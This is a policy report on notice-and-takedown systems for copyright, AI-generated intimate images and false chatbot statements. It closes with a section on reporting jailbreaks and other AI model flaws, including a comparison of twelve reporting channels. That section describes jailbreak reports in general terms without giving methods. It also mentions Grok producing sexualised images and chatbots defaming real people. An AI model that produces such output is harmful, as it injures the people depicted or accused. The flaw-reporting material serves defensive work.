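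Most of the improvement came from the outside body, which the researchers had programmed never to make a mistake, so a real one would do worse. The companies' own first decisions became significantly more accurate only for the easy mazes. This gives modest support to Balkinization's *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019), which argues that small fees for wrongful removals would lead platforms to invest in better decisions. The companies also wrongly kept material in 18% of all decisions, up from 12%, although this rise fell just short of statistical significance.

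The percentages depend on the payoffs the researchers chose, and students judging mazes have no family photos or reputation at stake. The experiment is more useful as evidence about motives. The users who stopped complaining did so because they had learned that it wasn't worthwhile, not because they were intimidated or ignorant of the law. The EU's dispute bodies are a weaker version of this arrangement, because a platform can ignore their decisions.

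### Why few people contest a notice

In Penney's survey, 34% of respondents said they would challenge a notice they believed was wrong, 36% said they would not, and 30% did not know. Those who would not or did not know most often gave cost as a reason (81%), followed by time (66%), a wish to avoid trouble (53%), not knowing how to challenge a notice (34%) and not understanding the legal issue (28%). Yet people with higher incomes were no more willing to challenge a notice. Some respondents may have named cost because it is easier to admit than fear, or because they imagined hiring a lawyer when a counter-notice would have been enough.

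Many people do not know that they can reply to a notice. Copyright Evidence Wiki's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021)* summarizes a survey of fan creators, who make videos, stories and art based on existing works. It reports that about 75% were unfamiliar with the DMCA, and even those who knew of it could not describe it properly. Authors Alliance's *The Missing Stakeholder of DMCA 512* (2020), which draws on a survey of more than 2,000 fan creators, reports that repeatedly accused creators may lose their accounts, a serious threat to small creators who depend on a platform to reach an audience. Fiala and Husovec suggest that some users also fear retaliation, such as a platform quietly showing their posts to fewer people.

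US law requires users who want a post restored to send a sworn counter-notice, which gives the accuser their name and address and may lead to a lawsuit. Someone who posts under a pseudonym about a violent former partner could have to tell that person where to find them to get a post back. Seltzer (2010), in *Free Speech Unmoored in Copyright's Safe Harbor*, compares the sworn statement to a loyalty oath that American veterans once had to take to get a tax exemption. A person may be willing to post a quotation they consider lawful but unwilling to swear that it is.

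Users who accept these risks still have to wait. Seltzer, who founded the Lumen database, describes how YouTube removed several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements in October 2008 after complaints from broadcasters including CBS News and Fox News. The advertisements used less than ten seconds of news footage to comment on the issues, which Seltzer considers clear fair use. On 13 October the campaign asked YouTube to have lawyers review complaints about political candidates' videos before acting on them.

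YouTube refused the next day. It said it did not want to favour one kind of user and, as an intermediary, lacked direct access to the facts about ownership and infringement. If the campaign had sent a counter-notice that day, the legal window for YouTube to restore the advertisements would have run from 28 October to 3 November, the day before the election.

McCain's campaign was not intimidated, and it had lawyers and its own website, but its advertisements were still off YouTube for more than a week. Most people lack those resources. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Counter-Notice Does Not Fix Over-Removal of Online Speech* (2017) disputes the European Commission's suggestion that year that safeguards such as counter-notices could correct wrongful removals. The McCain case shows one reason for doubt, since restoring the advertisements could not recover the lost time.

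### Forwarding, removal and strikes

Forwarding a notice doesn't remove any content, so any chilling effect has to come from fear. Penney's survey is the closest evidence because it asked people to imagine receiving a personal legal threat, and it suggests that the fear could be considerable. But the respondents were American, and no study has examined what recipients of forwarded notices in Canada stop doing. A letter explaining that the recipient need not reply should frighten people less than one demanding a settlement, though nobody has tested this.

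A forwarded notice could also affect people who never received it, since 76% of Penney's respondents said they would be more careful about what they said after a friend received one. Removal usually affects only the material in question, unless it also makes the person who posted it nervous. Matias and colleagues observed people after Twitter had both removed a tweet and told them why, so their results cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the removal. The loss of lawful material is better documented than the silencing of the people who posted it, because tests with false complaints show directly that companies remove such material.

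Strikes threaten everything a person does through an account. In the thesis, Penney assumes that most users with suspended blogs or Twitter accounts were repeat infringers. The notices support this, because there was a likely or possible defence to only 15% of notices about suspended blogs and 19% of notices about suspended Twitter accounts. But a suspension also removes every lawful post on the account, including those no one complained about. The thesis did not count these posts, so its figures show how many accounts were closed but not how much lawful speech was lost with them.

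The claim that strikes against an internet connection harm other members of the household is inferred from the fact that one subscription usually serves everyone at an address. France hardly ever disconnected anyone, so its experience provides little evidence to test the claim. Warnings alone can cause the same harm. A parent who has received two may forbid all file-sharing at home, including by a daughter who uses it to download free software for her course. The regulator would count the household as one that did not reoffend.

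## Who pays for a notice regime

Someone has to find the problem, send the notice, check it, act on it and answer questions from the accused user. If the notice is mistaken, the accused user also suffers worry or loses material or money. Other burdens are harder to see and appear in nobody's accounts. Under France's three-strikes scheme, for example, a daughter can no longer download free software for her course.

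| Cost | Forwarding (Canada) | Removal (United States) | Strikes (France and New Zealand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the wrong | Copyright owner | Copyright owner | Copyright owner |
| Sending the notice | Owner, at almost no cost per notice | Owner, at almost no cost per notice | Owner, at almost no cost in France and up to NZ$25 in New Zealand |
| Checking it | Provider, for form only | Host | Public authority in France; provider, then the Tribunal, in New Zealand |
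| Responding | Provider | Host | Mainly taxpayers in France; provider in New Zealand |
| Answering users | Provider | Host | Public authority in France; provider in New Zealand |
| Being wrongly accused | Subscriber, who may worry | User, who loses the material for a time or for good | Account holder, who may have to pay |

Copyright owners bear the cost of finding infringements everywhere, and they resent it. The *Music Community Submission in Re DMCA 512*, filed for a US government review, compares taking down pirated music notice by notice to "bailing out an ocean with a teaspoon". Intermediaries complain about the costs in the rows below. CDT (2016), a digital rights group, accepted in its own filing that the growth in notices had increased the burden on both sides.

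### Free forwarding in Canada

Canadian law allows a minister to set a maximum fee for forwarding notices. If the minister sets none, providers may not charge. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, Parliament passed the forwarding rules in 2012 but postponed them so that the government could consult on them and on possible regulations. The rules took effect in 2015 without a fee. The Court found that no minister had set one by 2018, and no later fee regulation has come to light.

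During the consultations, Sarraj notes, telecommunications companies said they already forwarded notices at their own expense. TekSavvy had not taken part in that voluntary system, so the law created a new expense for the small company. According to TekSavvy's *Copyright FAQs*, about 3,000 notices a day were arriving in late December 2014, just before the law took effect.

By 2018 TekSavvy was receiving thousands of notices a week, and its software could process fewer than half. Its representative told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology (*Evidence*, 2018) that forwarding was "an expensive and difficult service" that the company had to provide free and without fail. TekSavvy had spent heavily on a system to receive notices and had hired staff to run it. After forwarding the notices, it also had to answer customers who called about them.

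Rogers handles far more notices. Its representative told another parliamentary committee that it sends roughly 2.4 million a year (Techdirt, 2018). But copyright owners registered with Rogers can submit notices in a standard format through an electronic portal, and software then matches the address to an account and emails the customer.

The format of notices can matter more than their number. If an employee needed five minutes to open, check and forward a notice, handling half of Rogers' 2.4 million notices this way would take 100,000 hours a year, or more than 50 full-time staff. Handling one in 100 would take slightly more than one full-time employee. The five minutes is an assumption, since neither company gave the committee a cost per notice, but the calculation shows why every provider at the hearing wanted a standard form. A standard form would cost senders very little, because most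 of them already use software.

Providers also risk owing the copyright owner at least $5,000 if they fail to forward a valid notice, but they normally owe their customers nothing for forwarding a dubious one. TorrentFreak (2019) reported that when some senders ignored the ban on settlement demands, providers were too afraid of the potential liability to intervene. The easiest way for a provider to avoid liability is to forward everything, which leaves subscribers to work out whether a notice is genuine.

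Telus asked the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology to let courts reduce these damages when a provider acted in good faith and the copyright owner suffered little harm. Providers would then risk less by stopping a suspicious notice, but owners could be less sure that their valid notices got through.

### Paying for a name

In *Rogers v. Voltage*, the Supreme Court considered who should pay for identifying a subscriber. Voltage and other film companies wanted Rogers to identify one subscriber for free. They argued that Rogers already had to match the address to a customer to forward a notice, and that the law barred it from charging for that work.

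Rogers asked for $100 an hour plus tax. The judge who first heard the case accepted that rate and estimated that the work would take an hour at most, so Voltage would owe about $113, plus $500 for Rogers' legal costs. The Federal Court of Appeal thought that most of the work duplicated what the law already required, and awarded Rogers nothing.

The Supreme Court held that Rogers has to pay for the matching and checking that forwarding requires, and for keeping accurate records. The claimant pays the reasonable cost of using those records to find the person's name and physical address. Rogers does not need either to forward a notice, and may know only which email account to send it to.

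The line between the work a provider must do at its own expense and the work it can charge for is hard to draw in practice. Rogers followed eight steps for each request, including a check for cloned modems and three separate checks that it had the right customer. The majority sent the case back to the first judge to decide which of these steps Rogers should already have carried out at its own expense. Justice Côté would have allowed Rogers to charge for all eight if the process was otherwise reasonable. She pointed out that a customer's details may change between the notice and the court order, and that a mistake at this stage exposes the wrong person to a lawsuit.

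Less than two weeks after the ruling, Rogers asked Parliament's industry committee for a fixed rate of $100 per IP address. The rate would have covered only court-ordered identification, not forwarding notices. TekSavvy's representative thought $100 was probably in the right range, but had not calculated his own company's costs.

At $100 each, the 1,500 to 3,000 requests of this kind that Rogers was receiving each year would bring in $150,000 to $300,000. Voltage, which hoped to sue about 55,000 people, would have to pay $5.5 million to learn all their names, so it would have a reason to start with the people against whom it had the best evidence. A similar charge for identifying a single anonymous harasser would be small beside the lawyer's bill, but it would still add to what the victim has to pay before the case begins.

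### What a fee does

TekSavvy also wanted a small fee for forwarding. It argued that when notices are free, a sender can profit even if only a few recipients pay a settlement, and can profit more by sending more notices. If one recipient in 500 pays $300, each notice brings in 60 cents on average. At a fee of $25 per notice, the sender would spend $12,500 to collect that $300. Canada's later ban on settlement demands removes much of this income where senders obey it. Telus, which supported a fee, argued that the ban would not stop fraudulent notices or notices containing phishing links, but that a fee would discourage both.

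New Zealand's fee shows how strongly a charge can affect the number of notices. In 2012 the film studios' anti-piracy body there told the government that its members had sent no notices because of the fee. The recording industry's body, which had sent a few thousand, wanted the fee cut to NZ$2 or less. One Canadian provider sent 2.4 million notices, and Canada has only about eight times New Zealand's population, so population differences explain very little of the gap.

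The fee may not be the only thing limiting the number of notices, though. The 28-day gap between notices to the same account holder also limits it. The industry bodies were lobbying for a lower price, so they had a reason to blame the fee. Nobody has compared the same scheme with and without a fee.

If Canadian senders had to pay $25 for each of the 2.4 million notices Rogers handles each year, they would owe that one provider $60 million a year. Rather than pay that, they would send far fewer notices and choose which infringements to report, probably starting with new films in the weeks when those films earn most. Rogers would have less work, and fewer subscribers would get mistaken letters, but only because fewer letters would go out.

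But senders would choose to report the infringements worth the most money to them, which may not be the ones that do the most harm. The problem is worse outside copyright. If a pupil found a fake nude image of herself on ten websites, a fee of $25 per notice would require her to pay $250 to ask for its removal. She could not recover the money from sales, and she might not have it.

A regime could charge only those who send many notices. If the first 100 notices a year were free and each further one cost ten cents, the pupil would pay nothing, and a firm that sent 2.4 million would pay about $240,000. Some firms would split their notices among many accounts to stay under the limit, so the intermediary would have to know who the senders are. The price would also have to be high enough to affect firms' decisions, and nobody has tested how high that is.

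### France's public bill

In France, taxpayers pay for the authority that receives the reports and writes the letters, while copyright owners pay the firms that monitor file-sharing. According to totals published in the French press in 2020, Hadopi, the authority at the time, had received about €82 million in public money since its creation, and the fines from its cases came to about €87,000.

That comparison, which critics often make, is a poor measure of the scheme's value. The budget also paid for research and for promoting legal services, and the warnings were meant to reduce piracy, not raise revenue. A scheme that deterred everyone would collect no fines. It would be better to compare the budget with the amount of piracy the warnings prevented, but that amount cannot be determined from the French evidence.

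Public funding also limits the number of letters, and Arcom sends only about one for every 14 reports. When senders pay little to report, a public authority with a fixed staff has to leave most reports unanswered or automate the work. Arcom can at least choose which reports to pursue on public-interest grounds, such as repeated infringement, whereas in New Zealand the choice is left to whoever can pay the fee.

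### How free notices became automated

American hosts process copyright notices for free in return for protection from liability. In 1998, people wrote most notices by hand, which limited how many they could send. As pirated copies multiplied, copyright owners hired firms whose software could find and report thousands of them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study* (2015), a request for public comments, put the number of notices that service providers received at more than a million a day.

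People cannot read notices at that rate. At one minute each, a million notices would take nearly 17,000 hours to read, the work of more than 2,000 people on eight-hour shifts, every day of the year. The biggest recipients therefore built software to process the notices that senders' software produced. Senders then had reason to send even more, because they could expect a quick response to any number of notices. Each side responded reasonably to the other, but as a result almost nobody read the notices.

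In their 2016 study, Urban and colleagues also interviewed and surveyed online companies about how they handled notices. They used "DMCA Classic" for companies where people still reviewed a modest number of notices, and "DMCA Auto" for companies that had automated the work. A third group, "DMCA Plus", went beyond the statute, for example by filtering uploads or giving favoured senders direct tools for removal. Smaller companies feared that a sudden surge in automated notices would force them to buy systems they could not afford, or that courts and copyright owners would come to expect every company to do what the largest platforms did.

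The Organization for Transformative Works is a non-profit that hosts fan fiction. Tushnet, a law professor who works with it, testified to the US Senate that it had more than four million works and over a million registered users, but no paid employees and a budget under $400,000 a year. It received less than one copyright notice a month. Most were invalid, such as attempts to claim rights in a title, and volunteer lawyers reviewed each one carefully. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million, about 250 times the organisation's annual budget, on Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted material on YouTube.

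In a government roundtable discussion published on her blog, Tushnet (2016) said that most service providers, like hers, received relatively few notices, and that this was a reason not to design the rules around Google's problems. Careful review takes little work when notices are rare, and it protects users better than software does. But her organisation cannot control how many notices it gets. One anti-piracy firm scanning her organisation's site could send more notices in a day than its volunteers had read in ten years.

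Hosts have paid these costs to keep the liability shield, which *Cox* may have made less valuable to them. Corwin (2026) argues in *No Safe Harbor* that the Supreme Court has in effect nullified the shield. That overstates the change for hosts, because they can still face claims that they profited from infringement they could have stopped. But a host that decides it needs the shield less can save money by reading fewer notices or ignoring them, and copyright owners will then have to pay for more lawsuits.

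An AI company with a free reporting form could start the same cycle. This may take a few years, because most of its senders are individuals with one complaint. But anyone can now ask an AI agent to search for harmful outputs and write up hundreds of them, whereas copyright owners needed specialist firms to report at scale. If the company responds by having its own model read the reports, a parent's single complaint will get the same few seconds of automated review as the rest. This is a guess based on copyright, but a company can prepare cheaply by setting limits on bulk senders before they arrive.

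## Reports of harmful AI images and text

A parent who reports an AI-generated nude of her daughter wants the image gone and wants to keep anyone from making another. What a company can do depends on whether someone has published the image and who has a copy.

### Published images and private answers

If a boy posts a harmful AI image of a classmate on a social network, the network can delete it, much as a video site deletes a pirated film. If he made the image with a chatbot and only saved it to his phone, there is no public copy to remove. The chatbot's provider can erase the image from his chat history but not from his phone. Its only other options are to penalize the boy by closing his account, block a repeat, or change the model.

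Blocking repeats is harder with AI output than with copied films. Platforms usually recognise a previously removed image from its hash, a short code that software computes from the file. Identical copies have the same hash, and some systems can also match cropped or resized copies. But someone who asks an image generator for the same picture again gets a new file, whose hash doesn't match that of the removed image. The provider therefore has to refuse the request or have software check each picture before the user sees it. Either safeguard applies to every user, so it will also block some harmless requests, such as a shop's request to edit its swimwear catalogue.

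*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok generated 3 million sexualised images of adults and children in late 2025, within days of the social network X adding Grok's image editing to the main interface. Victims could not have kept up by reporting one image at a time. Unlike most hosts, X could both delete posts and restrict the tool. Nobody can restrict a model that runs on the user's own computer. The paper also cites a 2025 count of nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for making deepfakes. A site that distributes these files can delete them, but people who have already downloaded one can keep using it.

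### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023, classmates of two American high school students used "nudify" tools to turn photos from the students' social media profiles into fake explicit images. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes how the victims' families' call for federal action led to the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images on request.

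Only the person shown in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, can make a request. A teacher who finds a fake nude of a pupil therefore needs the pupil's authority to request its removal. Under copyright law, the photographer has the right to demand removal instead.

The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the publication was not consensual. None of it has to be made under penalty of perjury. For AI images, the Act defines a "digital forgery" as one that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture, so a humiliating but crude collage may not qualify. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that fake bikini pictures do not meet the definition of intimate imagery.

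The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these duties, says in its guidance that the 48-hour limit also applies to the copies. It advises platforms to accept requests from people without an account, number each request, and explain any refusal to the person who asked. If someone posts a new version of the fake with a different background, the victim may have to send a new request.

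The Act does not require the platform to tell the person who posted the image about its removal, let them reply, or restore an image that turns out to be lawful. It has no equivalent of the counter-notice in US copyright law, although a platform can choose to offer an appeal.

A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC can also pursue non-profits. These provisions don't give victims a right to sue the platform. The Act protects a platform from claims over an image it removed in good faith, if the circumstances made unlawful publication "apparent". The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the platform has no such protection when it decides a report is invalid.

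If the FTC imposed the full penalty for every mistake, a platform that is 99% sure an image is lawful would still face an expected penalty of about $530 for keeping it. The FTC cannot pursue every mistake, so the true figure is much lower, but deleting the image costs the platform almost nothing. A platform that ignores a valid request under the Take It Down Act breaks the law, whereas an American host that ignores a copyright notice only loses its liability shield.

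A platform's duties depend heavily on what counts as a "valid" request, which the Act does not define. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), another law firm's commentary, sets out two readings. A request might be valid once it contains everything on the statutory list, or only if the image really is an intimate one published without consent. On the first reading, a platform checks only the form of a request, as a Canadian internet provider does with a copyright notice, but must then delete the image rather than forward the notice. On the second, it may have to decide within two days whether a former couple agreed to share a video. The Act's protection for good-faith removal seems to be written for platforms that look at the facts, so a platform that automatically deletes every reported image may not be fully covered. ZwillGen concludes that the protection is most certain in the easiest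 cases.

### Whether the Act reaches AI tools

The Act covers public services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and those that regularly publish or make available intimate images without consent. Social networks clearly qualify. Harlan and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act covers companies that build image tools but do not regard themselves as hosts.

The FTC has taken a broad view of which companies are covered platforms. On 20 May 2026, the day after the duties took effect, it announced warning letters to 12 companies offering nudify tools, because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC (2026) told each company that staff had "reason to believe" it was a covered platform, but that the letter was not a formal determination. The companies had 48 hours to contact the agency about how they would comply.

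Even if courts accept this view, a removal form on a nudify site may not help many victims. The pupil would have to know which of the sites made her picture. The right to removal also applies only to an image "published on the covered platform", which would presumably include one in a public gallery of users' creations but probably not one shown only to the boy who ordered it. The threat of a penalty might still persuade some of these companies to close, which would help victims more than the form.

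The Act's criminal provisions leave the same gap, because they punish publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making it. According to Harlan and colleagues, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia have made creating such images a crime too. Minnesota banned nudification tools, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the tools but considers the ban far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A rule about tools can prevent private images that no notice would reach, but legislators have to define the tools without including ordinary photo editors.

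### Enforcement so far

On 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that ignored a valid removal request or never set up a process for handling them. The week before, it had reminded 15 large companies of their duties, including Meta, TikTok, X and Discord. The agency was still urging victims to use the site in September, in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No total for these complaints is known, nor is any FTC lawsuit against a platform over its removal duties.

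Prosecutors have moved faster under the criminal provisions. ZwillGen reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department announced a case involving websites that allegedly published AI-generated intimate images, and seized their domain names. NCOSE, an American campaign group that lobbied for the law, calls these the first domain seizures under the Act in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). Seizing a domain blocks access to every image at that address, including images whose victims never knew about them.

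### False reports and the case for speed

Miers accepts that intimate images published without consent do serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". According to Techdirt, platforms will remove content without checking the requests, because the deadline is short and the Act doesn't penalize false requests. The article describes the danger as greatest for sex workers and for gay and transgender people, whose lawful posts already attract hostile reports. It also notes that President Trump vowed to use the law against unflattering speech about himself. Critics worry that the FTC will enforce the law selectively, because it alone decides which platforms to punish.

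The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of this abuse, shares the free-speech groups' fears. It warned that the removal provisions were "highly susceptible to abuse" because they contain no safeguards against false complaints.

There are no published figures on how often such complaints occur. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of copyright requests through its open web form likely to be false, but that rate may not apply here. Few strangers have a reason to pose as the victim of a fake nude, but a vindictive former partner might pose as a model to get her lawful, paid work removed, and a politician might report an embarrassing but newsworthy picture. Techdirt asks platforms to publish how many requests they receive and reject, and how many images they restore, none of which the Act requires.

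The case for fast removal is that deleting the original image achieves much less once other people have saved or reposted it. Techdirt's article, though critical, also describes victims' fear that an image will appear whenever an employer or a new partner looks them up, and acknowledges that quick removal could ease that fear.

Between February and May 2026, mostly before the 48-hour duty began, Harlan and colleagues tested the reporting forms and read the policies of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search to learn what happens to a reported image while the platform makes a decision. TikTok and X stated that a reported post would disappear from the reporter's own feed but stay visible to everyone else. The other five did not say what would happen before a decision, and none of the seven gave a clear timetable for making one. Because the researchers could not measure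 how long real images stayed up, their findings are strong evidence of what platforms tell victims but weaker evidence of what platforms do.

Harlan and colleagues want platforms to remove an image as soon as someone states that it shows them without their consent, then check the claim and restore the image if the claim was wrong. The argument is strong as long as restoration works. If ten of 100 requests were false and checking took two days, leaving every image up during the check would expose 90 victims for two more days, while removing them all would hide ten lawful images for the same time. But the Act requires only removal. Without an appeal, the ten lawful images would stay down permanently, and some of the people who posted them might lose income. Harlan and colleagues therefore call for a strong appeal process, as do the Act's critics.

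Companies already differ in how much they check. Bluesky's *Take It Down Act Notice* says the social network removes such images whenever it identifies them, even without a signed report. The web host Pressable's *Take It Down Act Notice* asks senders for an additional statement to reduce misuse, and suggests that they first contact the site's owner directly, if possible. Contacting the owner may be sensible when a careless blogger has reposted a picture, but if the owner is a violent former partner, it tells him that the victim has found the site. Forwarding a notice that names the victim would create the same danger, so Canada's method is a poor fit for these reports.

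### The European Union's broader rules

Under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can report any illegal content to a host, so a teacher can report on a pupil's behalf without the pupil's authorisation. The Act sets no general deadline in hours for acting on a report. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it gives the person who posted the material a statement of reasons and, on most platforms, a free appeal. Article 23's penalty for repeated unfounded notices does not apply to a single malicious report, but an appeal can undo at least some of the damage.

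These rules apply to AI output in some settings but not others. A fake nude on a social network is illegal content whatever software made it. A large platform's wider duties also cover an AI generator built into it. Harlan and colleagues note that the European Commission was investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok before deploying it.

A separate chatbot is harder to classify as a hosting service. Hosting means storing information that a user has supplied, while a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model and may be visible to only one person. If the company also runs a gallery of users' pictures or public pages for shared chats, those parts look much more like hosting. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, but Article 16 applies to hosts, so that alone would not give the pupil a form to fill in.

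### A vetted filter in France

Point de Contact's *Rapport de Transparence 2025* shows how one of the EU's trusted flaggers works. The French association takes reports of illegal material from the public, and Arcom made it a trusted flagger in March 2025. Its lawyers check each report against the law before they write to a company.

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 122,317 |
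| Reports processed | 79,691 |
| Items found illegal | 45,825 |
| Notices sent to companies | 29,640 |
| Items removed | 28,800 |

The lawyers found illegal material in about 57% of the processed reports. The other 34,000 or so never reached a company, which is the best available evidence for the value of a vetted filter. But about 49,000 of the reports received came from partner hotlines in other countries, through a network that deals with child abuse images. Those were presumably more reliable than reports from the public, so the share of the public's reports that concerned illegal material may be lower than 57%.

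Point de Contact found 45,825 illegal items but sent 29,640 notices. It passed child abuse images hosted abroad to the hotline in the host country, and other items disappeared before it had written to the company.

Four lawyers did this work, averaging nearly 20,000 reports each, or about 90 per working day. Software helped by recognising images they had already seen. Even so, more than 42,000 reports went unprocessed. Reports had risen by 186% in a year, with no comparable increase in money or staff. A filter of this kind spares companies a lot of work, but it can also make victims wait.

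The 97% removal rate mostly reflects one French hosting company, OVHcloud, which removed everything reported to it. It received nearly 90% of the notices because of a single image site on its servers that child abuse networks were exploiting. The removal rate was 73% for the 3,097 notices to other companies and 58% on very large platforms, where Point de Contact attributes much of the shortfall to X. Across all companies, 555 of the 1,532 items involving sexual violence stayed online. The main problem in that category is intimate images shared without consent.

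Lawyers' approval therefore did not ensure removal, perhaps because some companies disagreed about the law and others did not cooperate. Trusted status could have helped with only the 715 notices (2.4%) that went to online platforms, because only platforms have to give trusted flaggers priority. Point de Contact wants the duty to cover hosts, internet providers and search engines as well. The figures include no comparison with notices from ordinary people and do not separate AI-made images from real ones.

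A body such as Point de Contact could still help with AI images, because its lawyers assess whether publishing the image is illegal, which rarely depends on how someone made it. A pupil reporting a single picture gets an expert who can write the notice for her. The difficulty is funding. Member platforms, including Meta, Google and TikTok, provided 12% of Point de Contact's budget in 2025, and X, also a member, stopped contributing in 2026. Point de Contact proposes an EU fund that could draw on fines under the Digital Services Act, which would make flaggers less dependent on the companies they report.

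### False statements about real people

A chatbot can also tell a user that a real person committed a crime. Unless the user repeats the claim, nobody else sees it, and the next user who asks may get a different answer. The accused person may never find out.

In 2023 Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer proposed, in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, that the EU extend its notice-and-action and trusted-flagger rules to the developers of such models. The same year Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley examined, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, whether US law would hold developers responsible for what their models write. They saw many obstacles to liability but argued against giving AI companies blanket immunity. The law professor Eugene Volokh suggested requiring a company to block a particular false and damaging statement once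 it learns of it.

Deciding what to block is difficult in practice. OpenAI's ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. By late 2024 the chatbot was cutting off its answers when it was about to write his name or one of several others. Such a filter blocks the false claim, but it also blocks every true statement about him and about other people with the same name. A narrower filter would have to recognise the accusation in any wording, including a translation or a hint, so it would miss some versions. Retraining the model might correct the claim with fewer side effects, but a company is unlikely to do so for each complaint.

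Courts have so far ruled on individual statements and have not created a general procedure. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist who had asked about a lawsuit that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that the chatbot could be wrong and soon found that the claim was false, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. He also had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law.

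A German court was stricter that September, when it provisionally ordered xAI to stop Grok from spreading a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Grok had posted the claim publicly on X, so other people could read it and the company could remove it.

Neither case tested what happens when a company receives a precise complaint about a private answer and the model then repeats the falsehood to someone else. The company could no longer claim it didn't know about the error, so a complaint might matter legally even without a notice law. A useful complaint would have to include the question, the exact answer, the date and the model's name, because the company may get a different answer when it tries to reproduce the error.

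## Reports of jailbreaks and other model flaws

A company that receives a flaw report also has to reproduce what the sender saw. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to write scam messages about one time in 20. An employee who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of getting only refusals, and may then reject an accurate report. The employee would have to try it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once.

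Someone who reports a jailbreak or other model flaw isn't accusing a user, so a mistaken report wastes the company's time but silences no one. The exception is when the company overreacts and tightens its filters so much that the chatbot also refuses harmless requests, such as a bank's request for sample scam messages to train its staff.

The AI company that receives a flaw report also has to fix the flaw, so it can check the claim much better than a web host can check who owns a photograph. But it also has a reason to call the flaw minor, because repairs cost money and stricter filters annoy customers. US copyright law gives hosts a reason to act on weak notices, whereas an AI company that ignores a strong flaw report usually faces no penalty.

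The same flaw often affects several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one company may leave the others exposed, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

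### Twelve places to send a report

For the FLARE-AI project, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. AI companies run four of them, and the rest belong to security bodies, public databases and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

| System | Fields in the form | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other organisations | Route to publication |
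|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security flaws | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI flaws | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, security flaws | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center, a US university body | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, run by a US non-profit | 53 | No | Yes | No |
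| AI Vulnerability Database | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC, an incident database | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three systems accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a route to publication, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The coordination count is based on stated processes, so it is compatible with the finding that AI developers seldom tell rivals about flaws. OpenAI's form for harmful content, the one an ordinary user is most likely to find, offers none of these options.

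Short forms are easier to complete but give the recipient less information. Only Google and the CERT Coordination Center ask on their forms whether the flaw is already public, which strongly affects how quickly a company has to act. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about the OpenAI and Anthropic channels. Some people post their jailbreaks on social media instead, so the company learns of the flaw at the same time as anyone who wants to misuse it.

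Reports involving child sexual abuse material carry a further risk, because possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this.

### One report for many companies

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that people can report a flaw to several existing systems with one form. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academic researchers. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw and send it to the right team.

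The form has eight steps. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the report ends and the website directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting a biased output does not have to describe an attacker's methods. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

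People who report flaws rate the harm to individuals separately from the harm to society. Academic researchers asked for this because a chatbot that flatters its users may do little damage to any one of them but a lot across millions.

The software then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' computers can read. If the reporter has named a model, the software suggests which developer, security bodies and databases to notify, and the reporter chooses among them. People can also download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

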